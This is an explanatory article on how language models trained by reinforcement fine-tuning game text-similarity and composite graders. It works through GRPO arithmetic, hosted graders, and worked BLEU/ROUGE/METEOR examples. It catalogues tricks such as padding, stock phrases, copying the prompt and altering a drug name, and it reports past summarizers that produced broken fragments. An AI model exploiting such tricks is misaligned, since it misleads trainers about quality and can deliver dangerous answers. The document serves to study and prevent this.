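# How models game text-similarity, partial-credit and weighted composite rewards in reinforcement fine-tuning

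## How a grader's score becomes a training signal

Reinforcement fine-tuning adapts a language model that has already finished its general training. The customer supplies a set of prompts and a grader, a rule or program that turns any answer into a number, usually between 0 and 1. The model writes its own answers to the prompts, the grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Supervised fine-tuning, the older method, trains the model to reproduce stored answers. Reinforcement fine-tuning often has a stored correct answer too, called the reference answer, but only the grader uses it, so the model learns about it solely through the score.

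Training therefore increases whatever the grader computes. If the grader counts the words an answer shares with the reference, the model will learn to write answers that share more words with the reference. Whether those answers are also better depends on the metric.

### One training step

*Reinforcement fine-tuning*, OpenAI's guide to its hosted service, gives the example of a model that answers customers' questions about a firm's security practices. One prompt is "Do you have a dedicated security team?", and the reference answer states that a dedicated team follows strict protocols for handling incidents. A second language model grades the explanation. It gives 1.0 to a fully correct answer, 0.75 to one with minor omissions, 0.5 to a partly correct one, 0.25 to one that is significantly inaccurate or lacks important information, and 0 to a wrong one.

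A training step begins with sampling. The model under training is a policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible answers, so drawing from it several times with the same prompt yields different answers. These form a group. With four answers the result might look like this (the answers and scores are invented, the scale is OpenAI's):

| Answer | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
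| Yes. A dedicated team handles incidents under strict protocols. | 1.00 | +0.50 | +1.26 |
| Yes, there is a dedicated security team. | 0.75 | +0.25 | +0.63 |
| Security is a priority for the company. | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.63 |
| No, there is no such team. | 0.00 | −0.50 | −1.26 |

The last column follows GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. For answer i with score rᵢ, the advantage is

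Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. Here the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.395, so the first answer gets 0.5 / 0.395, or about 1.26.

Subtracting the group's average gives the software a baseline. Raw scores between 0 and 1 would make answers more likely by different amounts but never less likely, whereas the advantage is positive for answers above the average and negative for those below it. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the method that *DeepSeekMath* simplifies, gets its baseline from a second network trained to predict rewards, typically about as large as the model itself. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the memory the second network would need. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, on about 144,000 questions.

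For each token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer, the software then works out which change to the model's parameters would make that token more probable and moves the parameters in that direction, in proportion to the advantage. A negative advantage reverses the direction. GRPO also compares each token's new probability with its probability at the time of sampling. It stops updating on a token once the ratio of new to old probability has moved outside a narrow band around 1 in the direction of the update. This keeps any one batch from changing the model very much.

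Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, because the grader scores the answer as a whole. A stock opening phrase in the first answer above gets the same +1.26 as the words that made the answer right. The effect on the phrase averages out only over many groups, and only if the phrase appears equally often in good and bad answers. A token's weight can also depend on the answer's length. *DeepSeekMath* divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, so a long bad answer is penalized less per token than a short bad one. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which uses a GRPO variant named DAPO, divides by the token count of the whole group and so gives each token equal weight.

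Dividing by the standard deviation can make small differences in similarity scores count as much as large ones. If the four scores had been 0.52, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48, the mean would still be 0.5, but the standard deviation would be about 0.016, and the four advantages would be the same as in the table. A difference of a few hundredths in word overlap, which may reflect only a choice of synonym, would then move the model as strongly as the difference between a right answer and a wrong one. Because the advantages are relative to the group's mean, the highest-scoring answer gets a positive advantage even if all four answers are wrong.

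### Groups with equal scores

If all four answers get the same score, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The standard deviation is also zero, so the software would divide zero by zero. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains models to use tools in mathematical reasoning, avoids this by adding a small constant to the denominator. *Reasoning Curriculum* keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

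Such groups are common with a pass/fail grader. If a model solves a given problem one time in twenty, a group of four answers will all be wrong about 81% of the time. A group of 64 will all be wrong only about 4% of the time, but that rises to about 53% if the model succeeds one time in a hundred. OpenAI therefore warns customers that a model with a 0% success rate on a task cannot improve through this method, and that a model already at the maximum score will not benefit either.

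This is the main reason designers want graded scores. *Graders*, OpenAI's documentation page for scoring functions, begins its design tips with a recommendation to "produce a smooth score, not a pass/fail stamp". A graded score separates answers that a pass/fail check would treat the same, including different wrong answers. Training then reinforces whatever distinguishes the higher-scoring answers, whether or not it is a step towards being right.

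### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking, or gaming, means raising the measured reward while the quality the designer wanted stays flat or falls. The model doesn't have to intend this. Some sampled answers happen to score better than they deserve, and the update makes similar answers more frequent.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea precise. They distinguish the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, from the proxy, which training actually uses. Write J₁(π) for the average true reward of a policy π and J₂(π) for its average proxy reward. The two rewards form a hackable pair if there are two policies π and π′, among those under consideration, such that

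J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, the true reward and the proxy rank the two policies in opposite orders.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each room is truly worth 1, a proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is incomplete, but it never reverses the true order. A proxy that rewards only the attic does reverse it, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone (1) above cleaning the other two rooms (0), although the true values are 1 and 2. Equal weights can also cause a reversal. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 3 and the proxy gives 1 for each, the attic and bedroom together score 2 and the kitchen scores 1, although the true values are 2.5 and 3. If the kitchen were worth 2, there would be no reversal. A grader that averages over the fields of a form, with the same weight for trivial and important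 fields, has the same structure as this equal-weight proxy.

The robot follows a fixed plan, whereas a language model samples its answers from a probability distribution. For the set of all such random policies, Skalse and colleagues prove a much more restrictive result, that a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted average over outcomes, so the size of each score matters as well as the order.

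A partial-credit grader can rank answers correctly and still give a higher average score to the worse model. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the user and scores 1, while an empty answer is worth 0 and scores 0. A near miss, which resembles the reference but is wrong for the user's purpose, is worth 0.1 and scores 0.9. The grader ranks these three answers correctly. But a model that always produces the near miss averages 0.9 on the grader and 0.1 in true value, while a model that gives the right answer half the time and an empty answer otherwise averages 0.5 on both. Checking that a grader puts sample answers in the right order, as OpenAI suggests for model graders, is therefore useful but insufficient.

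Almost everything fails this definition, so it cannot help a customer choose between two imperfect graders. A single reversal is enough to fail, even if training would never reach it, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is conservative. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a test with a fixed threshold. The proxy must first correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and hacking has occurred if the trained policy earns less true reward than the base policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. The *Correlated Proxies* definition does not cover cases where the score rises but true quality stays the same, which a customer who has paid for the training would presumably also call a failure.

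Reward hacking is hard to detect from the reward curves alone, because the same grader scores both the training and validation data. A trick that works on every prompt will raise the two curves together. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the guide to the equivalent service on Azure, says that a large divergence between training and validation rewards may indicate reward hacking, but divergence is more likely to indicate ordinary overfitting. OpenAI's service keeps the three intermediate versions of the model with the highest validation reward, so it would tend to keep a model that had learned a successful trick. A better check, which OpenAI also recommends, is to have human experts rate the answers and to look for a model that scores well with the grader but poorly with the experts.

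### The KL penalty

The usual safeguard inside the training loop is a KL penalty. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty grows as the policy drifts from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement training began.

In PPO the penalty is part of the reward. *DeepSeekMath* instead subtracts it directly from the quantity that training maximizes, multiplied by a coefficient β of 0.04. For a token with probability p under the policy and q under the reference model, the estimate of the divergence is

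q/p − log(q/p) − 1

which is zero when the two probabilities agree and positive otherwise. Suppose training has raised a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4. Then q/p is 0.25, the estimate is about 0.64, and the cost after multiplication by β is about 0.025.

Differentiating the expression shows that the penalty pulls the token back with a strength of β(1 − q/p), which is 0.03 here. Since q/p cannot be negative, the pull on a token that has become more common never exceeds β, or 0.04, however far the policy has moved. The first answer in the table pushes its tokens forward with a strength of 1.26. This comparison understates the penalty somewhat, because advantages within a group sum to zero while the pull continues at every step. The penalty can outweigh the grader's preference when that preference varies from one group to the next, but at this setting it looks too weak to stop a trick that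 raises the score nearly every time it appears.

The penalty also discourages good changes as much as bad ones, so two recent papers, *AgentMath* and *Reasoning Curriculum*, leave it out to encourage exploration. *Reasoning Curriculum* rewards only a correct final answer to a mathematics problem, which leaves fairly little to exploit. Leaving out the penalty may be less safe for a customer with a word-overlap grader.

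Customers of hosted services may be unable to set the KL penalty. For reinforcement jobs, Microsoft documents the settings used in supervised fine-tuning, plus settings for the frequency and size of evaluations, the amount of compute for exploration and the reasoning effort, but no KL coefficient. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning*, the technical reference for its interface, lists a "beta" setting for a penalty of this kind, but under direct preference optimization, a separate method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

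### Which graders a customer can use

OpenAI's documentation describes the following types.

| Grader | How it scores an answer | Possible scores |
|---|---|---|
| String check | Tests whether the answer equals, differs from or contains the reference | 0 or 1 |
| Text similarity | Measures resemblance to the reference with a metric that the customer selects | 0 to 1 |
| Score model | Another language model grades the answer under the customer's instructions | A range that the customer sets |
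| Python | Runs the customer's own function | Whatever number the function returns |
| Multigrader | Combines the scores of other graders in a formula | Depends on the formula |

Even the string check can be gamed. In its "contains" mode, an answer that lists "yes", "no" and "needs review" passes any question whose reference answer is one of the three.

The text-similarity grader offers eleven metrics. BLEU, GLEU, METEOR and six versions of ROUGE compare the words of the answer with those of the reference. Fuzzy match uses the RapidFuzz library to compare the two as strings of characters. Cosine similarity compares their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes to represent the meaning of a text. OpenAI marks cosine as "only available for evals", meaning it can be used to test a model but not to train one. Microsoft's list for Azure includes only the other ten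 metrics.

Python graders do not easily solve this, because their code runs without network access and with a fixed set of packages, which includes tools for ROUGE and fuzzy matching but no embedding model. Microsoft also has an endpoint grader in private preview, which calls a program on a remote server that could presumably compute embeddings. Apart from that grader, evidence about embedding rewards has to come from training runs outside these services.

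A multigrader's formula can use addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, powers, and functions such as minimum, maximum and square root. One multigrader cannot contain another. OpenAI and Microsoft both give examples of composite rewards that average a partial-credit similarity score with an exact check. OpenAI's example combines a fuzzy match on a person's name with an exact check on an email address, and Microsoft's combines a BLEU score with an exact check on a label.

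### Where the hosted services stand

OpenAI opened reinforcement fine-tuning to verified organizations in 2025, after an alpha programme (*Fine-tuning updates*). The only model available was o4-mini, a small reasoning model. The company is now closing the service. On May 7, 2026, it barred organizations that had never fine-tuned a model from starting, and on July 2 it cut off those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to create jobs from January 6, 2027, according to OpenAI's schedule as of mid-November 2026.

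OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning has probably already ended. The August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions. By mid-November, OpenAI no longer listed o4-mini among its upcoming retirements, which is consistent with a shutdown on schedule. If so, customers who can still create fine-tuning jobs have no model left to train with reinforcement fine-tuning. The same schedules also list retirement dates for all nine models that OpenAI allows as score-model graders, the last on January 14, 2027.

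Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on its own timetable, so OpenAI's shutdown dates do not by themselves end Microsoft's fine-tuning offer. Early in 2026 Microsoft told customers that from April it would be the only provider of fine-tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. In April Microsoft (2026) added o4-mini to its cheaper "Global Training" option and used a reinforcement job as the example. By June, according to its guide, Microsoft offered reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini to customers in general and of GPT-5 by invitation.

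Other providers work with open models. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* advertises reinforcement learning on Qwen, GLM and Kimi models, in which the customer writes the training loop and Together AI runs the hardware. *GRPO fine-tuning on Red Hat OpenShift AI* (Waters, 2026) shows how to use Red Hat's platform to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to make correct tool calls.

These providers differ in how much they disclose about the update. Red Hat names its method, GRPO, and a Together customer who writes the training loop can inspect the rule directly. OpenAI's guide mentions only "policy-gradient updates", a family of methods that includes GRPO, and Microsoft's guide gives no formula, so applying GRPO's arithmetic to either service is an inference. The finding that a score spread of 0.04 can produce as strong an update as a spread of 1 depends on dividing by the group's standard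 deviation, and it may not hold under another rule. But OpenAI does say that its service makes high-scoring answers more likely, which is enough to leave a grader open to gaming if it scores some bad answers too highly.

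## What BLEU, GLEU, ROUGE and METEOR count, and which wrong answers score well

The word-overlap metrics in OpenAI's text-similarity grader come from research on machine translation and summarization, where human ratings were slow and expensive. They count shared words but don't account for each word's role in the sentence, so a wrong answer that keeps the reference's wording can outscore a right answer that is worded differently.

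Suppose the prompt is "Should the patient take aspirin with warfarin?" and the reference answer is "The patient should not take aspirin with warfarin", because the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding. Output A drops "not", so it recommends the dangerous combination. Output B, "Avoid combining aspirin and warfarin in this patient", is correct. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the reference and B have eight words each and A has seven.

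### The formulas

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. For each n-gram g in the output, take the number of times it occurs there or the number of times it occurs in the reference, whichever is smaller. This is clipping, and it stops a repeated word from earning more matches than the reference has room for. In the notation of *Greedy Search with Probabilistic N-gram Matching for Neural Machine Translation* (2018), slightly simplified, the number of matches of length n is

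mₙ = Σ min(C_out(g), C_ref(g))

Precision pₙ is mₙ divided by the number of n-grams in the output. Recall is mₙ divided by the number in the reference.

IBM introduced BLEU in 2002. It uses precision only, for n from 1 to 4, and multiplies the result by a brevity penalty (BP), since a very short output could otherwise get perfect precision. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, give the formula as

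BLEU = BP × exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

where c is the length of the output and r that of the reference. With the usual equal weights wₙ of 1/4, the second factor is the fourth root of p₁p₂p₃p₄. Output A has precisions of 7/7, 5/6, 3/5 and 1/4, whose product has a fourth root of 0.59. The brevity penalty is e^(−1/7), or 0.87, and BLEU is 0.52. Output B shares "aspirin", "warfarin" and "patient" with the reference but no two consecutive words, so p₂ is zero and BLEU is zero.

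*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) introduced GLEU as a reward for single sentences. GLEU pools the n-grams of one to four tokens, computes one precision and one recall, and takes the smaller. Both have the same numerator, so GLEU is the number of matches divided by the n-gram count of the longer text. Output A has 22 n-grams and the reference has 26, with 16 matches, so A scores 16/26, or 0.62. Output B scores 3/26, or 0.12.

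Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004 for judging summaries. ROUGE-N uses n-grams of a single length, so ROUGE-1 compares single words and ROUGE-2 compares pairs of consecutive words. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The length of that list divided by c is the precision, and its length divided by r is the recall. Each version can return precision P, recall R or their harmonic mean, F1 = 2PR/(P + R). For output A, P is 7/7 and R is 7/8 in both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, so F1 is 0.93. For output B, F1 is 0.38 in ROUGE-1 but 0.25 in ROUGE-L, because "patient" comes last in B and near the beginning of the reference.

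METEOR pairs individual words. Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, first link identical words, then words with the same stem, then synonyms from the WordNet dictionary, with each word used at most once. They combine precision and recall into a mean that leans heavily towards recall:

Fmean = 10PR / (R + 9P)

The matched words then fall into chunks, which are runs that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts. The score is

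METEOR = Fmean × (1 − 0.5 × (chunks / matched words)³)

Output A has seven matches in two chunks, "the patient should" and "take aspirin with warfarin", so the penalty is about 1% and the score is 0.88. Output B's three matches form three chunks, so the penalty is 50% and reduces its Fmean of 0.375 to a score of 0.19. The synonym step finds no matches in B because B rephrases the whole sentence instead of swapping individual words for synonyms.

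| Metric | A: drops "not" | B: correct paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| GLEU | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| BLEU-4, no smoothing | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| METEOR (2005) | 0.88 | 0.19 |

Every metric gives the higher score to the dangerous answer. The example is invented, but Callison-Burch and colleagues found a milder case in a 2005 evaluation of Arabic–English translation. One system garbled the news that a man named Kharazi would boycott a conference, and two judges gave it 3 and 2 out of 5 for conveying the meaning. A second system conveyed everything and got 5 and 4. Their overlap with the four human references was nearly the same. The garbled version matched 27 single words and 10 four-word sequences, and the good one matched 24 and 12. Across the whole evaluation, human judges ranked the second system first, but BLEU ranked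 it sixth. English speakers had edited that system's output, which may have moved its wording away from the references.

Word order affects these scores less than one might expect. Callison-Burch and colleagues point out that BLEU permits any rearrangement that keeps matching pairs of adjacent words together. An output of k words with b matching pairs therefore has at least (k − b)! orderings with similar scores, which came to 40,320 for one 18-word translation. Output A has seven words and five matching pairs, so the formula gives two orderings, A itself and "Take aspirin with warfarin the patient should". The second gets exactly the same BLEU, GLEU and METEOR scores as A, and only ROUGE-L falls, to 0.53.

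### BLEU on a single answer

IBM meant BLEU for whole test sets. It adds up the matches and the n-grams over all sentences before computing the four precisions. If A and B together were a test set, the precisions would be 10/15, 5/13, 3/11 and 1/9, and BLEU would be 0.28. B has no matching word pairs, which lowers this score but doesn't make it zero. A grader in reinforcement fine-tuning has to score B alone, and Banerjee and Lavie warn that the geometric mean is then zero if any one of the precisions is zero.

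A short answer also contains few long n-grams. An eight-word answer has five four-word runs, so a single match changes p₄ by 0.2, and a three-word answer has none. If three of the four answers in a training group score zero and the fourth contains one matching four-word run, GRPO's formula gives the fourth an advantage of +1.73, however low its score is. The easiest four-word run to match is probably a common phrase.

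Smoothing replaces the zeros with small positive numbers. One common method adds 0.1 to any match count that is zero, which raises B from 0 to 0.04 and leaves A at 0.52. Another adds 1 to both the match count and the total for word pairs and longer runs, which gives B 0.18 and A 0.60. Smoothing restores differences among weak answers, but their size depends on the method. Under the second method, an eight-word answer whose only match is the word "patient" gets 0.14, not far below the correct paraphrase's 0.18. OpenAI doesn't document which smoothing its BLEU grader uses, if any. A customer who writes a Python grader can choose the smoothing method, since OpenAI includes the NLTK language-processing library in that environment.

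METEOR was designed to score single sentences, but it agrees with human judgments much better when its scores are averaged over a system's output. Across seven Chinese–English translation systems, METEOR's average score for a system correlated with human judgments at 0.964, against 0.817 for BLEU. For individual translations, METEOR's correlation was 0.331 on the Chinese data and 0.347 on the Arabic. Part of the drop probably comes from noise in the human ratings, which averages out over a test set. Random errors in a grader would also tend to average out over many training groups, but errors that consistently favour one kind of answer remain, and a model can learn to produce that kind of answer.

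### Which ROUGE score the hosted graders return

Whether extra words raise a ROUGE score depends on whether the grader returns recall, precision or F1. OpenAI's documentation doesn't specify which it returns. The guide refers only to "the ROUGE score", and the technical reference lists rouge_1 to rouge_5 and rouge_l with no option to choose recall, precision or F1. Microsoft likewise says only that the equivalent grader on Azure returns a single number between 0 and 1.

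Other tools differ in which ROUGE scores they return, so there is no safe default to assume. Microsoft's *Textual similarity evaluators* says that its separate ROUGE evaluator returns precision, recall and F1. In one sample output, recall is 1.0, precision 0.46 and F1 0.63, as would happen if a 13-word answer contained all six words of a reference. TensorFlow's *TF.Text Metrics* defines ROUGE-L as the F-measure but also returns all three. string2string, an open-source library for comparing texts, lets the user choose. DataRobot, which sells AI software, returns the larger of precision and recall, so the one-word answer "aspirin" would score a perfect 1.0 on the example because that word is in the reference.

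F1 seems the most likely choice for OpenAI's grader, but that is a guess. One can check by submitting Output A to OpenAI's endpoint for running a grader on one sample answer. A rouge_1 score of 0.875 would mean recall, 0.933 would mean F1, and 1.0 would mean either precision or DataRobot's rule. A Python grader avoids this uncertainty because the customer chooses in code which number to return.

### Ways to gain overlap without a better answer

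The model has no access to the reference, but it can learn the usual content and length of references for this kind of prompt, and which of the prompt's words they tend to repeat. Most of the tricks below exploit this. Here are the scores for four wrong or empty answers to the aspirin question.

| Output | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 | GLEU | BLEU-4 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient should take aspirin with warfarin or not | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.96 |
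| The patient should not change the current treatment | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Should the patient take aspirin with warfarin | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| The patient should not take aspirin with food | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

All four beat the correct paraphrase on every metric.

**Padding.** The first row is output A with "or not" at the end. "Not" was the only reference word missing from output A, so adding it raises ROUGE-1 recall to 1.0 and METEOR from 0.88 to 0.96. Adding words never lowers recall, but it can lower F1. ROUGE-1 F1 equals 2m₁/(c + r), so extra words raise it if the share that produces new matches exceeds half the current score. An answer at 0.4 gains from padding if more than one added word in five matches. METEOR's Fmean equals 10m₁/(c + 9r), so the threshold is a tenth of the current Fmean. At 0.4 that is one word in 25, before the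 chunk penalty. An answer that gives output A and then the reference sentence contradicts itself, yet it scores 0.92 on METEOR.

BLEU and GLEU are harder to inflate by padding. Both depend on precision once the output is longer than the reference, so the same contradictory answer scores only 0.48 on each. METEOR's developers later made a separate version for optimizing translation systems, which may suggest that the standard version was less suited to that use. Denkowski and Lavie (2011) describe the separate version as "more balanced".

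**Stock phrases.** If most references in a dataset begin "The patient should not", the model can reliably get some score from those four words. In the second row they are the only matches, and the answer mentions neither drug. Callison-Burch and colleagues trace this weakness to BLEU's equal weighting of all words, which means that leaving out a drug name lowers the score no more than leaving out "the". GLEU, ROUGE and the 2005 version of METEOR also weight words equally. ROUGE-5 gives no credit for a four-word phrase, but it also gives none to most legitimate paraphrases. The direct remedy is to give content words more weight, and Denkowski and Lavie added a distinction between content and function words to METEOR 1.3. In group-based training, the reward stops reinforcing a stock phrase once every answer in a group contains it, but it doesn't push the model to drop the phrase.

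**Copying the source.** The third row repeats the question. All seven of its words are in the reference, so it gets the same ROUGE-1 score as output A without answering anything. In summarization, or in questions about a supplied document, the source is longer and references often reuse its sentences, so the model has more to copy. ROUGE-L, GLEU and BLEU score the repeated question lower than A because its word order differs, but they would not penalize a statement copied from a document.

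A different metric, also called GLEU, does address copying. Grammar-correction researchers needed to penalize systems that left errors unchanged, so the version in *GLEU Without Tuning* (2016) subtracts n-grams that occur more often in the source than in the reference. For the repeated question, "should the" and "patient take" would lower the score. OpenAI's "gleu" option is the Google metric, which ignores the source, so a customer would have to write the grammar-correction version as a Python grader.

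**Matching the expected length.** Because of BLEU's brevity penalty, pure filler can raise the score. A 50-word answer with a 100-word reference has a penalty of e^(−1), or 0.37. Another 50 words without a single match would cut each precision by about half but remove the penalty, so BLEU would rise by about a third. GLEU would stay the same, because it divides by the n-grams of the longer text, which is the reference until the output exceeds its length. ROUGE-1 F1 would fall most, by a quarter, and METEOR's Fmean would fall by only 5%. BLEU's gain is largest for answers far below the reference's length. It mostly vanishes for the eight-word aspirin reference, where adding the word "now" to output A lowers BLEU from 0.52 to 0.50.

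**Repetition up to the clipping limit.** Clipping counts a repeated word at most as many times as it appears in the reference. If "aspirin" appears there once, an output of "aspirin" written eight times gets a ROUGE-1 precision of 1/8 instead of 8/8. But long references repeat common words many times, which raises the limit. Suppose 40 of a reference's 100 words are common ones such as "the" and "of". An output of exactly those 40 words, in jumbled order, has a ROUGE-1 precision of 1, recall of 0.4 and F1 of 0.57. Metrics that depend on word order score it lower. BLEU and ROUGE-2 stay near zero because few runs of words match, and METEOR's chunk penalty can cut its score by up to half.

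**Changing one name or number.** The last row replaces "warfarin" with "food", which removes the warning about the drug combination, yet it scores at least 0.84 on every metric in the table. The error's position affects the score more than its importance does. A wrong word at the end of the sentence breaks one n-gram of each length, while a wrong word in the middle can break up to four four-word sequences. Replacing "not" with "now" reverses the advice and lowers BLEU to 0.50, but a harmless synonym in that position would lower BLEU just as much. METEOR might match the synonym through WordNet, which helps the right answer but doesn't lower the wrong answer's score. In a 100-word answer, one wrong dose in the middle leaves ROUGE-1 at 0.99 and both BLEU and GLEU at 0.97. If the other answers in the group give the right dose but differ from the reference in three or four words of ordinary phrasing,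 the answer with the wrong dose will probably get the highest advantage.

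## What happened when translation and summarization systems were trained on BLEU and ROUGE

Between 2015 and 2020, several research groups used reinforcement learning to train text generators directly on BLEU, ROUGE and similar scores, and most of them also asked people to rate the output. Their experiments closely resemble a hosted training job with a text-similarity grader. Most of the models were far smaller than today's and had learned a single task, so applying the results to a hosted service is an inference. The papers multiply scores by 100, so a BLEU of 39 is 0.39 on a grader's scale.

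### Higher scores, unchanged ratings

The standard method at the time was likelihood training, in which the model sees the first words of a reference and learns to make the reference's next word more probable. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) pointed out two problems. First, a model in use has to continue its own words, which it never had to do in training, so one mistake tends to lead to others. The paper called this exposure bias. Second, likelihood training works one word at a time, while researchers compared systems by the BLEU or ROUGE of whole outputs. Reinforcement learning addresses both problems because the model writes complete outputs and the metric is the reward.

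Training on BLEU or ROUGE from scratch didn't work. An untrained model picks almost at random from about 10,000 words at each step, so its outputs rarely get a useful score, and Ranzato and colleagues never got such a run to converge in reasonable time. Their method, MIXER, begins with ordinary likelihood training. It then applies the reward to only the last two or three words of each output and keeps the likelihood loss for the rest. The rewarded part grows in steps until it covers the whole output.

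MIXER raised scores on all three tasks tested. ROUGE-2 on news headlines rose from 13.01 to 16.22, BLEU on German–English translation from 17.74 to 20.73, and BLEU on image captions from 27.8 to 29.16. The headline gain did not extend to BLEU, however. The model trained on ROUGE-2 had a BLEU of 5.80, compared with 8.16 for the model trained on likelihood alone. Training on BLEU instead raised both scores, BLEU to 9.32 and ROUGE-2 to 15.1. A plausible reason for the difference is that Ranzato and colleagues computed ROUGE-2 as recall, which ignores surplus words, whereas BLEU penalizes them.

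They judged success by the metrics and printed a few sample outputs. One source sentence reports a warning that Greece risks bankruptcy if it does not take radical extra measures. The MIXER headline for it begins "greece does not take radical measures", which copies the source's wording but states the condition as a fact.

A year later, *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* included the missing human ratings. Google first ran likelihood training until the model stopped improving, which took about six days on 96 graphics processors for English–French. It then trained the model for about three more days on the GLEU reward, using the average score of 15 sampled translations as the baseline. The average BLEU of a single model rose from 38.95 to 39.92 on English–French. On English–German, it rose by about 0.4 points on the development data but fell from 24.67 to 24.60 on the test set.

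For the human evaluation, Google combined eight models into one system and had it translate 500 English sentences into French. Raters fluent in both languages scored each translation from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

| System | BLEU | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Likelihood training only | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| With reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
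| Human translation | – | 4.82 |

Google offered three possible explanations: the sample was small, a gain of 0.81 BLEU may be too small for raters to notice, and BLEU may not match what people value in a translation. Between the phrase-based system and the likelihood-trained one, human ratings rose by roughly 0.18 points per BLEU point. At that rate, a gain of 0.81 BLEU should have raised the rating by about 0.14, but the rating fell by 0.02. A sample of 500 sentences may be too small to detect a difference of 0.14, depending on how much the ratings vary, so the result doesn't prove that BLEU was a poor training reward. Google still left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data because of this result.

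Google could also get some of the BLEU gain without any training, by tuning two settings in its search for the best translation. One offsets a bias towards short outputs, and the other favours translations that cover the whole source sentence. On the English–French development data, reinforcement learning added about 1.7 BLEU points with both settings off, but only about 0.8 after Google tuned them. So roughly half of the gain from reinforcement learning seems to have come from better length and fuller coverage.

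### Unreadable summaries with the best ROUGE

The damage became obvious in summarization, where the source text constrains the content of the output less than in translation. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) used about 287,000 CNN and Daily Mail articles, whose reference summaries average 53 tokens. They started with a likelihood-trained model and trained it further in two ways, once with ROUGE-L as the only objective and once with a mixture of ROUGE-L and likelihood.

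Their method for the reward needs only two summaries per article. One is a random sample yˢ from the model. The other, ŷ, takes the most probable word at every step and serves as the baseline. The loss is

L_RL = (r(ŷ) − r(yˢ)) × Σ log p(yˢₜ)

where r is the ROUGE-L score and the sum runs over the words of the sample. The sample's lead over the baseline plays the same role as the advantage in GRPO, without the division by a standard deviation.

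For 100 test articles, five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 10 on readability (how well written it was) and relevance (how well it captured the important parts of the article). They did not know which model had written each summary.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
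| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained on ROUGE-L alone had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and the worst ratings on both questions. Its most common fault was a string of short, broken sentences towards the end. Its summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button missing a race in Bahrain starts with two good sentences and then reads, in part, "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It then has sentences consisting only of "In" and "And". This summary scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the likelihood model's summary of the same article and 44.0 for the mixed model's.

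The fragments match parts of the reference. In the reference, Lewis Hamilton "has out-qualified and finished ahead of" his team-mate Nico Rosberg. The output has "Button has out-qualified" followed by a fragment that begins "Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg". It reproduces most of this wording in the right order, but names the wrong driver and breaks the sentence in two. With scores this low, padding raises the score even if most of the added words match nothing.

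Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward. The resulting summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence. Repetition may also have been a problem, but the published summaries don't fully show it because the software blocked any three-word sequence from appearing twice in a summary.

Image captioning had a similar defect. The usual reward was CIDEr, an overlap score that gives rare n-grams more weight than common ones, and models trained on it tended to end captions on a word such as "a" or "on". *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior* (Guo, Chang and colleagues, 2018) enforced grammar outside the reward, using n-gram statistics to restrict which words the model could choose next. This made the captions more readable.

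### What the likelihood loss repaired

Paulus and colleagues defined their mixed objective as

L = γ L_RL + (1 − γ) L_ML

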